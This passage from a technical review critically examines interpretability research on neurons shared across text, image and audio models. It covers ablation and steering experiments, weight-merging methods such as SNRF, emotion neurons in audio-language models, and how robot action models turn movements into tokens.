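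The vision-language model also read a good deal of text and had already written out its reasoning. Because the score adds up a unit's effect over all tokens, a unit that responded only to words could pass the test in both models. Scoring the image tokens separately would show whether this happened.

### What the paired models have in common

The five pairs gave these results, with the Jaccard overlap in the last column:

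| Vision-language model | Text model | Shared units | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,703 | 74.5% |
| Idefics3-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,069 | 71.5% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-GRPO | 2,967 | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-GRPO | 2,645 | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,146 | 48.0% |

In the first pair, the two selections contain 6,312 different units, of which 667 are specific to one model and 942 to the other. Most of the shared units are key units, spread over nearly all layers, and value units are the second most common. There are two clusters, one before layer 6 and one after layer 20. Feed-forward neurons play a minor part in the other pairs whose layers Cui and colleagues describe, so the headline number mostly reflects attention rather than neurons in the usual sense.

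Chance doesn't explain the overlap. Qwen2.5-7B has 512 key units in each of its 28 layers, or 14,336 in total. Even if every selected unit were a key unit, random selections of the same size would share only about 2,100 units, an overlap of 24%.

But key units may stand out for reasons unrelated to reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B, groups of seven attention heads share the same keys and values, so removing a key unit disturbs seven heads, while removing a query unit disturbs one. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, also found that unusually large numbers consistently appear in particular regions of the queries and keys of many language models, but not in the values. A method that selects units with large effects would probably pick many of the same key units on any text.

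The locations don't clearly point to reasoning either. In *Bring Reason to Vision*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models made by merging the weights of text and vision-language models. They found that perception depends mostly on early layers and reasoning on middle-to-late ones. The cluster after layer 20 is roughly where their finding would place reasoning, but the cluster before layer 6 is where it would place perception.

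Common ancestry is an even simpler explanation for the overlap. Developers built both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from Qwen2.5 text models, training one further on mathematics and the other on images. The numbering of feed-forward neurons in a layer is arbitrary, since swapping neurons 10 and 500 along with their weights would not change the model's behaviour. Two models trained from scratch would therefore have similar neurons in the same positions only by chance. Many matching numbers show that later training left much of the original model in place. They don't show that reasoning about text and reasoning about figures led the two models to the same solution.

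None of the five pairs tests unrelated backbones. Cui and colleagues describe the LLaVA-Next pair as "cross-backbone" and take its 48.0% as a sign of universal units across architectures, but their own list of models gives LLaMA3 as the backbone of both models. InternVL2.5-4B isn't an exception, since they group it with the models built on Qwen2.5. Comparing unrelated backbones would first require a way to match units that doesn't rely on their index numbers.

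The comparison also changes the model, the subject (arithmetic or geometry) and the presence of a figure all at once. Running both sets of problems through the same vision-language model, along with ordinary text and photographs that require no reasoning, would be more informative. If attribution on the photograph captions selects the same 4,703 units, those units have no special connection to reasoning.

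### Zero on every test

The ablation results look dramatic. Cui and colleagues removed the shared units from three vision-language models and tested them on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures. All three scored 0.0. Removing equally many random units from the same layers and matrices did much less damage. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including tests from the paper's appendix, were:

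| Test | Original | Shared units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, with step-by-step reasoning | 48.8 | 0.0 | 36.4 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 54.5 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 50.3 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| MME (mainly perception) | 1,681 | 0 | 1,510 |
| POPE (whether an object is in the picture) | 86.2 | 0.0 | 75.9 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the shared units are both necessary for multi-step reasoning and specific to it, but the last two rows contradict the claim that they are specific. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a dog in the picture. These questions take no multi-step reasoning, and a model that always answered "yes" would get about half of them right, so a score of zero means that the model no longer gave usable answers. The units are clearly important, but removing them seems to have broken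 the model in general, much as masking did in the audio model that Huang and colleagues studied.

Text models can break in the same way after far smaller changes. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose removal makes a language model collapse. Removing just ten units from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 10 to about 96,000. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, removing between three and seven units was enough, and the models then scored zero on all seven benchmarks, from coding to factual questions. The researchers found the same units whatever text they used, in five languages, and the units stayed critical after further training.

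Qin and colleagues found most of these units in the feed-forward matrix that writes back to the residual stream, so the two lists may overlap little. But their experiments show why random ablation is a weak control. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing four critical units raised perplexity from 18 to 1.6 million, while removing any three left it below 25. Even a large random selection is unlikely to include a complete set like this, so removing it will look fairly harmless. A better control would remove units that have equally large effects on text unrelated to reasoning. One could also take those units out of the shared set and test whether ablating the rest still harms MathVista more than POPE.

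### Amplifying one neuron at a time

To find out what individual shared neurons do, Cui and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a constant while the model generated text, then counted how often each token appeared. When they amplified neuron 12953 in layer 14 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, numbers and other arithmetic tokens were prominent. When they amplified neuron 1889 in layer 10, the frequent tokens included "cube", "square" and "round". They then used GPT-4o to classify whether each neuron's ten most frequent tokens were mathematical. By this measure, 96.3% of the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 80.4% of those in Qwen2.5-VL-7B were related to mathematics.

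These percentages would mean more with a baseline. A model solving mathematical problems writes many numbers and operators anyway, and the published formula counts how often a token appears without subtracting how often it appears when nothing is amplified, so random units might also look mathematical on this test. Some published examples are less specific to mathematics. One unit in LLaMA3 favours number words and common words such as "the", and another favours full stops and closing brackets. Of the eight units that Cui and colleagues discuss individually, six are in feed-forward blocks and two are value units. None is a key unit, although most of the shared units are.

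Like any steering test, amplification also leaves open whether the model relies on the unit when it works out an angle from a figure.

### Copying weights from the text model

Cui and colleagues used the shared units to decide which weights to copy from a text model into a vision-language model. Their method, Shared Neuron Low-Rank Fusion (SNRF), needs no further training. For each weight matrix, it works as follows:

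1. Subtract the vision-language model's weights from the text model's, which gives a difference $\Delta$.
2. Break $\Delta$ down into simple patterns, ordered by size, and keep only the largest $r$ of them. The result is $\Delta^{(r)}$.
3. Set everything outside the shared units to zero, and add a fraction $\beta$ of what remains to the vision-language model:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{vision}} + \beta\, M_S\!\left(\Delta^{(r)}\right)$$

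Here $M_S$ is the step that keeps only the shared units. If a weight in a shared unit is 0.20, the corresponding entry of $\Delta^{(r)}$ is 0.08 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the new weight is 0.24. Cui and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, merging only the shared units does less harm than merging all weights when $\beta$ is small. One condition, which they assume but do not measure, is that the model's error rises faster for changes outside the shared units than inside them.

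The scores changed as follows. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, and all numbers are percentages:

| Model | MathVista, step-by-step | ScienceQA | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.6 → 55.2 | 52.5 → 75.1 | 1.8 → 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.8 → 53.3 | 54.5 → 55.4 | 11.6 → 17.9 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 60.4 → 60.6 | 97.4 → 97.3 | 0.0 → 18.6 |
| Idefics3-8B | 50.1 → 50.4 | 25.9 → 40.5 | 8.4 → 9.7 |
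| LLaVA-Next-8B | 35.8 → 36.5 | 74.4 → 74.6 | 5.1 → 5.1 |

MathVista scores rose by 1.7 points on average, with most of the gain in the two Qwen models. Scores on the standard MMMU and on POPE barely changed, so the merge did little damage.

The largest jumps are the hardest to interpret. Questions in MMMU-Pro have up to ten options, so guessing should give at least 10%, yet four of the five models started below that. A model that scores 0.0 is probably not giving answers that the scoring software can read, and learning to do so would raise its score even if its reasoning didn't improve. Cui and colleagues argue against this explanation because one of their MathVista scores, labelled "Format", fell by about one point on average, but the largest jumps weren't on MathVista.

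The starting scores on other tests also look low. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) reports 68.5% on MathVista and 87.8% on ScienceQA for the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 48.8% and 54.5% here. Differences in prompts or scoring must have caused these gaps of 20 and 33 points, and they could easily have caused a gain of 4.5 points too.

The comparisons with other methods also don't show that the choice of units matters. Cui and colleagues tried three other ways to merge weights, but applied them to the same shared units, and the results were similar. On MMMU-Pro, plain linear merging scored higher than SNRF in InternVL2.5-4B (20.9% compared with 18.6%), while SNRF scored higher in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (17.9% compared with 16.5%). The comparisons don't include a merge into equally many units outside the shared set. If that worked just as well,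 the gains would not depend on the overlap.

### Transfer without choosing neurons

Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, identify another problem with subtracting one model from another. Let $V$ be the weights of the vision-language model, $B$ those of a text model before reinforcement learning on mathematics, and $R$ those of the same text model afterwards. Then

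$$R - V = (B - V) + (R - B)$$

Only the second part, $R - B$, comes from the reasoning training. The first part contains every other difference between the two models, including what the vision-language model learned about images. SNRF works with the total, so its largest patterns may have little to do with reasoning.

Ji and colleagues kept the first part as it was and reduced the second to its single strongest direction in each matrix, rescaled to its original size. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the MathVista score from 75.0% to 81.0%, while merging the whole difference raised it to 76.7%. Random directions of the same size lowered it to 74.1%. Across three models and five tests, the selective version did better than the full merge in 12 of 15 comparisons. These results are better evidence than SNRF's that training on written problems can help with diagrams. However, the method did not select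 neurons, and it changed nearly all the attention and feed-forward matrices in the backbone.

Steering gives smaller gains. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* computes a steering vector by running a text model on GSM8K problems with and without the worked solution and averaging the difference in its internal state at the answer. Adding this vector to one layer of the matching vision-language model raised the MathVista score from 68.5% to 69.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 62.8% to 64.0% for InternVL2.5-8B.

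These results fit a narrower claim than Cui and colleagues make: a model may need separate components to take in a figure, but then reason about it much as it would about text. The matched tasks of Nikankin and colleagues support this more directly because they compare both forms of a problem within one model. One task presents a sum such as 56 + 14 either as text or as an image of the same characters. Swapping the components that process the sum itself between the two versions lowered performance to the level of random components, while swapping those at the question and the last token did not.

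They also found that vectors for image tokens resemble those for the equivalent text only in later layers, after the rest of the model has used them. So they took the vectors from a later layer, inserted them into an earlier one and ran the model again. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about a third of the gap to the text versions. This figure somewhat overstates the gain, since they chose the best pair of layers for each task. But the same change helped the text versions less in about 79% of cases, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

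## Sounds and voices heard by a text-trained model

Text can reproduce the characters in a picture of a sum, but it can only describe an angry tone of voice ("the speaker feels angry"). A model trained only on text has therefore never processed the tone itself. Yet a text-trained backbone connected to an audio encoder can often name a speaker's emotion or the animal in a recording. If it does this with the neurons that respond to the matching words, findings from text should partly apply to sound.

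### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a language model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they are English, Chinese, code, pictures or sound. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines what the separate senses contribute to a concept.

The evidence for sound comes from one model, SALMONN. Researchers compared its internal state for each of 1,000 labelled clips with its state for each label, such as "duck quacking" or "playing cello". They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In the middle layers, clips were more similar to their own labels than to the labels of other clips.

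They also played animal sounds to the model and asked, "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13 they added the output vector of another animal's name and subtracted that of the real one. When the new animal wasn't a mammal, "yes" became less likely, and stronger interventions had a larger effect. The question doesn't ask for the animal's name, so the model couldn't answer by repeating the inserted word. Its later layers can therefore use an English word vector while it processes a sound. Steering can't show whether a bark normally produces anything like the vector for "dog".

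### Neurons for an angry voice and an angry sentence

Lin and colleagues tested the idea with individual neurons in three audio models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. They used 500 recordings for each of four attributes: emotion (five labels), animal sounds (nine), the speaker's gender (two) and spoken language (eight). They also wrote five short descriptions of each label, such as "The speaker feels angry" and "This is an angry voice".

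The model processes a recording followed by a question, and in a separate run it processes a description alone. The researchers average each neuron's activation over the sound tokens in the first run and over the words of the description in the second, then over all examples of the label. Subtracting the neuron's average for the other labels then gives its score, which they call distinctiveness. Ranking all neurons by distinctiveness gives one list for sound and one for text. The shared neurons for a label $c$ are those in the top $k$ of both:

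$$S(c) = \text{Top}_k^{\text{audio}}(c) \cap \text{Top}_k^{\text{text}}(c)$$

For the overlap tests, the researchers used a fifth of the recordings to pick the $k$ that gave the most overlap, and measured the overlap on the rest. The chosen $k$ was always 100 or 200.

### Whole vectors compared with a few neurons

Lin and colleagues argue that cosine similarity is a poor test of the semantic hub because most of a long vector has nothing to do with the label. To show this, they compared every sound label with every text label and split the similarity $M_{ij}$ of sound $i$ and text $j$ into parts:

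$$M_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta_j + \delta\,[i=j] + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ covers sounds that resemble every text, $\beta_j$ covers texts that resemble every sound, and $\delta$ is the extra similarity of matching pairs. If $d$ is the average similarity of matching pairs minus that of mismatched pairs, the share of the variation that comes from matching is

$$\frac{(|C|-1)\,d^2}{\sum_{i,j}(M_{ij}-\bar{M})^2}$$

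where $|C|$ is the number of labels and $\bar{M}$ the average of all the similarities.

Suppose female voices have a similarity of 0.62 with sentences about female speakers and 0.50 with sentences about male speakers, while male voices have similarities of 0.60 and 0.52. Matching pairs average 0.57 and mismatched pairs 0.55, so $d$ is 0.02. The sum in the denominator is 0.0104, so the share is 0.0004 / 0.0104, or about 4%. The rest comes from the "female" sentences being closer to both kinds of voice.

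The same formula works for the overlap between lists of neurons. The table gives both shares, along with the average Jaccard overlap of matching and mismatched pairs:

| Model | Attribute | Share, whole vectors | Share, neurons | Overlap, matching | Overlap, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Animal | 8.7% | 70.1% | 0.245 | 0.093 |
| | Emotion | 0.9% | 25.0% | 0.174 | 0.113 |
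| | Gender | 0.2% | 76.0% | 0.144 | 0.070 |
| | Language | 0.2% | 55.1% | 0.177 | 0.089 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Animal | 9.7% | 67.1% | 0.264 | 0.100 |
| | Emotion | 1.1% | 45.5% | 0.202 | 0.115 |
| | Gender | 0.0% | 68.6% | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| | Language | 0.4% | 59.3% | 0.216 | 0.090 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Animal | 0.1% | 9.2% | 0.094 | 0.075 |
| | Emotion | 1.6% | 52.0% | 0.121 | 0.074 |
| | Gender | 1.9% | 91.7% | 0.127 | 0.046 |
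| | Language | 0.1% | 9.7% | 0.125 | 0.087 |

With whole vectors, matching labels explain at most 9.7% of the variation. With neurons, they explain between 9% and 92%, and more than with whole vectors in all 12 cases. Matching pairs also overlap significantly more than mismatched ones in all nine cases that the researchers could test. (Two genders allow too few rearrangements of the labels for a significance test.)

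The comparison between the two methods changes both the number of neurons and how their activations are processed. The neuron lists come from activations with the other labels' average subtracted, while the whole vectors contain the raw averages. Computing the cosine similarity of the whole vectors after the same subtraction would show how much of the improvement comes from looking at a few neurons and how much from removing the common background.

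For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, an overlap of 0.174 means that matching lists of 100 neurons share about 30. Mismatched lists, such as those for angry voices and sad sentences, share about 20, while random lists would share almost none. So around two thirds of the overlap does not depend on the particular emotion. This is probably because distinctiveness is a plain difference, so neurons whose activations vary widely rank high for many labels. The higher overlap between matching lists is evidence that some sharing is label-specific, but not every neuron in $S(\text{angry})$ is specific to anger.

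### Making a silent clip sound happy

For the steering test, Lin and colleagues computed a change from text alone and applied it while the model processed sound. Suppose the recording is of a sad voice and the target answer is "happy". Each shared neuron for "happy" gets a new activation:

$$\tilde{m}_i = m_i + \lambda\left(\mu_i^{\text{text}}(\text{happy}) - \mu_i^{\text{text}}(\text{sad})\right)$$

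The two averages in the brackets come from the written descriptions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength, from 0.5 to 5.

They also steered the model on silent clips, replacing the "sad" descriptions with five sentences such as "This audio contains complete silence". If a neuron averages 1.2 on the happy sentences and 0.2 on the sentences about silence, a $\lambda$ of 5 raises its activation by 5. Without steering, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" for 20% of the silent clips. Steering the shared neurons could raise this to 100%, while the best of five random sets of neurons reached 45%. The effect did not depend on changing how the model read the question, because steering the shared neurons only on the sound tokens still produced "happy" every time at the highest strength. Random sets steered the same way produced it at most 30% of the time.

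Silence contains no evidence of happiness, so the answer must have come from the text-derived change.

Across all models and attributes, steering beat the random sets for 42 of 72 labels: 18 of 24 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 of 24 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 of 24 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. It worked best for emotion, succeeding for 13 of 15 labels, compared with 12 of 27 for animal sounds. Because most of the shared neurons are in later layers, the researchers repeated the emotion test in Qwen2.5-Omni with random sets drawn from the same layers, and the advantage was almost unchanged.

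Random neurons may still be too weak a control. The shared neurons are on the text list because their activations differ most between labels in the written descriptions, and the size of the push depends on that difference. If the same formula is used for the random sets, the neurons in them get much smaller pushes. A better control would steer neurons that are on the text list but not on the sound list. If steering those worked as well, the overlap with sound would be irrelevant to the result.

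### Removing the shared neurons

The ablation test addresses whether recognition depends on the shared neurons. Lin and colleagues pooled the shared neurons for all labels of an attribute, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on that attribute and on the other three. They repeated this with longer and longer lists and noted when accuracy fell more than 10% below its starting value and stayed there. An ablation counts as selective if this happens to the target attribute before it happens to the others. The table also shows how many labels they could steer:

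| Model | Attribute | Labels steered | Neurons removed when the target declines | Neurons removed when the others decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Animal | 4 of 9 | 1,745 | 36,014 |
| | Emotion | 5 of 5 | 1,618 | 71,812 |
| | Gender | 2 of 2 | 1,255 | 264,115 |
| | Language | 7 of 8 | 3,817 | 107,461 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Animal | 6 of 9 | 984 | 123,275 |
| | Emotion | 4 of 5 | 5,862 | 180,203 |
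| | Gender | 1 of 2 | 74,073 | 251,664 |
| | Language | 6 of 8 | 19,538 | 102,782 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Animal | 2 of 9 | 5,973 | 5,973 |
| | Emotion | 4 of 5 | 10,336 | 26,763 |
| | Gender | 0 of 2 | 317 | 93,948 |
| | Language | 1 of 8 | 5,430 | 5,430 |

Ablation was selective in 10 of the 12 cases. In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating fewer than 1% of the backbone's neurons was enough to affect the target attribute. Nine of the ten selective results held in at least 90% of 2,000 resamplings of the test data. The tenth, for gender in Audio Flamingo 3, held in only 39%, so it is doubtful.

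These results are more convincing than the large drops from masking neurons in *MINER*, where the audio model seems to have stopped giving usable answers. When performance on the target attribute declined here, all of the models' answers were still readable, except for 2% in Audio Flamingo 3's gender test. Performance on the other attributes also held up.

The researchers also tested whether the choice of neurons depended on the wording of the descriptions. For the emotion task in Qwen2.5-Omni, they replaced the emotion words with synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry" and "joyful" for "happy". The shared neurons chosen with the new words overlapped with the original ones by 0.52 to 0.53, compared with about 0.05 for mismatched emotions, and ablating them did nearly as much damage as ablating the originals. The neurons therefore respond to more than one particular word.

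The overlap figures come from lists of 100 neurons, though, while the ablation tests used much larger lists. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating 1,000 neurons per label lowered accuracy by 8.7%, and ablating 2,000 lowered it by 13.0%. All the ablation tests used recordings. The shared neurons also respond to written descriptions, but the study doesn't test whether the model needs them to answer written questions about emotions or animals. Ablating the same neurons on matching text questions would test this.

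### Why one model differs

Unlike the other two models, DeSTA2.5-Audio has a frozen backbone, receives written transcripts of speech, and comes from a different model family (Llama 3.1 8B instead of Qwen2.5-7B).

The transcript probably explains the weak results for spoken language. Every clip in this task comes with a transcript in the speaker's language, and Lin and colleagues could identify the right language from at least 83% of the transcripts. If someone speaks Korean, the backbone receives Korean writing, which still reveals the language when steering pushes the sound tokens towards French. The results for animal sounds need another explanation, because about 94% of those clips have an empty transcript and only around 1% of transcripts name the right animal (one reads "Woof!"). The frozen backbone or the different model family might be responsible, but three models aren't enough to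 tell which. Comparing frozen and trained versions of the same backbone would separate the two explanations.

The successes in this model are more informative than the failures, because its frozen backbone was trained only on text. Ablating 317 shared neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the total, lowered accuracy at identifying the speaker's gender, a task in which the transcripts contain only the spoken sentence. But steering failed for both genders. The model apparently depends on these neurons, but pushing them in a direction taken from text doesn't reliably change its answer.

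Qwen2-Audio and the translation model SeamlessM4T differ even more. In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) looked separately in speech and text for units that distinguish one input language from another, counting units throughout the models, including those in attention blocks. In Qwen2-Audio, 45% to 47% of the top 1,000 units for a language in one modality were also among the top units for some language in the other. In SeamlessM4T, the overlap was 5% to 7%, lower than the roughly 14% for random units from the same parts of the model.

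Nakai and colleagues suggest that the audio encoder could explain the difference. Qwen2-Audio's encoder started from Whisper, which learned to turn speech into text, while SeamlessM4T's learned from speech alone. But DeSTA2.5-Audio also uses a Whisper encoder and still gave weak results for spoken language, so the encoder can't be the whole explanation.

In SeamlessM4T, causal effects can also cross in the other direction, from speech to text. Nakai and colleagues selected units for the output language while the model transcribed speech, then changed them while it repeated written text. Changing units selected after about ten words or word pieces switched 81% of the output to the target writing system in transcription and 40% in text repetition. Changing units selected at the first step had almost no effect. In a typical example, a German sentence came out as a mixture of German and Chinese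 with its meaning largely intact. These units are for producing a language, so the result doesn't contradict the low overlap for recognising one.

### Anger in a voice and in a face

The main ablation test by Lin and colleagues removes the neurons for all emotions together, so it can't show whether the "angry" neurons matter specifically for angry voices. Xiutian Zhao and others at Johns Hopkins University have tested this in a series of studies. They use the contrastive score from the work on culture-sensitive neurons, which is a neuron's activation rate for its top emotion minus its rate for the second-highest. They measure activity at the gate.

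Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, began with speech alone. Ablating the top 0.5% of neurons for an emotion lowered accuracy on that emotion by 11.7 to 14.6 percentage points in three models, while accuracy on the other emotions rose slightly. The results depended heavily on the score used to select the neurons. In Audio Flamingo 3, ablating the neurons that were active most often lowered accuracy by about 35 points, whichever emotion the researchers had chosen them for.

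Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, then compared voices with photographs of faces. They studied Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni, using five categories: anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. For each one they took 100 recordings and 100 photographs that the model had classified correctly, and selected the top 0.5% of neurons separately for each sense. That is about 2,650 neurons per emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni. They then ablated each set while the model classified new voices or new faces. The table shows how accuracy on the matching emotion changed, in percentage points:

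| Model | Faces, face neurons removed | Faces, speech neurons removed | Speech, speech neurons removed | Speech, face neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | −25.8 | −18.1 | −14.9 | −8.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −10.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −10.4 | −7.2 | −11.7 | −7.3 |

Accuracy on the other emotions fell by at most 0.7 points on average, and ablating random neurons lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Ablating neurons from the other sense lowered accuracy by 52% to 78% as much as ablating neurons from the same sense. Steering also transferred between the senses. Multiplying the speech neurons' activations by 1.5 raised accuracy on matching faces by 1.8 to 6.9 points, and doing the same to the face neurons raised accuracy on matching voices by 2.4 to 4.0 points.

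The two sets overlapped little, although more for matching emotions than for mismatched ones. The emotions with the most overlap varied by model. In Gemma, for example, they were anger, happiness and sadness, but in Qwen2.5-Omni they were only happiness and sadness. It's unclear whether the few common neurons account for the transferred damage, or whether different neurons perform similar functions, as when Nikankin and colleagues swapped text and image circuits. Ablating only the common neurons, and then only the rest, would answer this.

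It is also not certain what these neurons represent. Both tests offer the same five written options, so a "shared" neuron might help the model choose the answer "anger" without helping it detect anger in a voice or face. Removing such a neuron would make the model answer "anger" less often, which would lower accuracy on angry examples and raise it slightly on the others. Accuracy on the other emotions did rise slightly in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the options and asked for only a letter, which rules out neurons tied to a particular letter but not neurons tied to the word "anger". They accept that some of the late-layer neurons may help choose the answer.

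Restricting the ablation to the image or sound tokens would help to separate perception from the choice of answer. Lin and colleagues did this for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, and the ablation was still selective, although it took 12,804 neurons instead of 1,618. The choice of answer is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect in this model. The speech results are less certain for MiniCPM-o-4.5, whose accuracy on voices was 27.5% before any ablation, when guessing would give 20%.

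### Speaking with emotion

Some audio models also produce speech. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Kimi-Audio to repeat neutral sentences in an angry, happy, sad or surprised voice without changing the words. They selected neurons using only attempts in which a classifier recognised the intended emotion and no more than 15% of the words were wrong.

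Amplifying emotion neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni made its speech more emotional but less accurate. Doubling the activations of the top 0.5% of neurons for an emotion raised the share of outputs with that emotion by 4.3 percentage points according to one automatic judge and 3.6 according to another. Doubling the activations of neurons for other emotions had almost no effect. In a listening test, 20 people preferred the steered version 62% of the time and the unsteered version 27% of the time. But the word error rate rose from 19% to 30%. Tripling the activations produced larger gains in emotion but raised the error rate to 204%, or about two errors for every word in the reference text. The same method had practically no effect in MiniCPM-o-4.5.

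Qwen2.5-Omni passes the backbone's output to a separate module that synthesises the voice. When Zhao and colleagues selected and steered neurons in that module, the emotion barely changed. The neurons that did affect emotion were in the middle and later layers of the backbone, which suggests that the backbone largely determines the tone of voice before the module produces the sound.

The study doesn't compare neurons for speaking angrily with neurons for hearing anger. Qwen2.5-Omni can do both and appears in all of these emotion studies. Researchers could use angry sentences, voices, faces and the model's own angry speech to select four sets of neurons, then test each set on the other tasks.

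### How much overlap to expect

A small overlap between the neurons selected for voices and faces does not by itself show that a model processes them differently, because lists from a single sense can also differ a lot. In the speech generation study, the researchers repeated their selection using attempts that people, instead of a classifier, had judged successful. The model, the task and the collection of recordings were the same, yet the average overlap between the two sets of neurons was only 0.118, although their distribution over the layers was almost identical. Selection on a few dozen examples is evidently noisy, so lists from two senses would not be expected to overlap more than two lists from the same sense.

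Languages differ in a similar way. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) selected emotion neurons separately for speech in several languages and found very little overlap. To see why, they split each neuron's rate of activity for an emotion $e$ in a language $\ell$ into parts:

$$P^{(\ell,e)} = m + u^{(\ell)} + b^{(e)} + \gamma^{(\ell,e)} + \varepsilon$$

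Here $m$ is the neuron's usual rate, $u$ is a shift for the language, $b$ is the effect of the emotion in every language, and $\gamma$ is the extra effect of that emotion in that language. A neuron that is 10 points more active for anger in every language has a $b$ of 10 and a $\gamma$ of zero. After correcting for sampling noise, the researchers estimated that the common effect $b$ accounts for from 30% of the emotion-related variation among the top neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni to 59% in MiniCPM-o-4.5.

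Each language came from a different collection of recordings, so the language-specific part also includes differences in actors, microphones and style. The comparison between voices and faces has the same problem, since the voices come from podcasts and the faces from a separate photograph collection. Measuring the effect of the sense itself would require the overlap between two speech collections and between two face collections as a baseline. Videos of people speaking would be better still, because they record a voice and a face at the same moment.

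### A model that never learned words

A model trained only on sound also has neurons for emotion and gender, so finding such neurons doesn't show that they came from text. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, studied an audio model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons that learned by filling in hidden parts of recordings, without any text or labels. They looked for neurons that were active mainly for certain classes of sound in eight datasets of everyday noises, speech and music, and found them for nearly every class, with about 102 per class on average. A model of the same design that learned from labelled sounds had only 55 per class, and none for about half of the combinations of gender and nationality in one dataset.

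In the model without labels, neurons for female voices in one dataset also responded to female voices in another, and the same was true for male voices. Musical notes in the same octave shared neurons even if they came from different synthesisers. But the overlap depended more on sound than on meaning. Neurons for coughs in one dataset overlapped more with neurons for dogs than with neurons for coughs in a second dataset. Neurons for trains overlapped with those for wind, perhaps because outdoor recordings of trains contain wind. Anger shared more neurons with happiness than with most other emotions, and both tend to produce energetic speech.

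In the audio-language models, the neurons for barking overlap with those for sentences about dogs. Acoustic similarity can't explain this, because a written description has no pitch or loudness. The overlap must come from the text-trained backbone or from the training that connects it to the encoder. The encoder may already do much to distinguish one sound from another, as seems to happen with pictures, though the encoders in those systems differ from the model that Kawamura and colleagues studied.

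The ablation tests were small. Switching off 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly. In music, switching off 26 neurons shared by classical and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop, possibly because the model had relied on those neurons too much. Switching off randomly chosen neurons made little or no difference in either test.

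## Changing a robot's motion through neurons labelled with words

When developers train a vision-language model to control a robot, they teach it to output movements, so it no longer needs to produce words like "slow" or "up". Yet Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that many neurons in these models still promote such words. They forced some of these neurons to be highly active and checked whether the robot's movements changed to match the words.

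### How a movement becomes a token

*OpenVLA* (2024) uses a typical method. It starts from a vision-language model whose backbone is Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters. At each step the robot arm needs seven numbers, which set how its gripper moves, turns and opens. For each number, *OpenVLA* divides the range containing the middle 98% of the training values into 256 equal bins. If this range is −2.56 to 2.56 cm for sideways movement, each bin is 0.02 cm wide, and a movement of 1.01 cm falls in bin 178 (counting from 0).

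Llama's vocabulary has room for only 100 new tokens, so the developers overwrote its 256 least used tokens with the bins. They then trained the model on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations, counting errors only on these action tokens. The model outputs seven action tokens in a row to move the arm one step.

All seven numbers use the same 256 tokens. Token 178 means a sideways shift in one of the seven positions and a rotation in another, so a neuron that promotes it does not correspond to any one movement.

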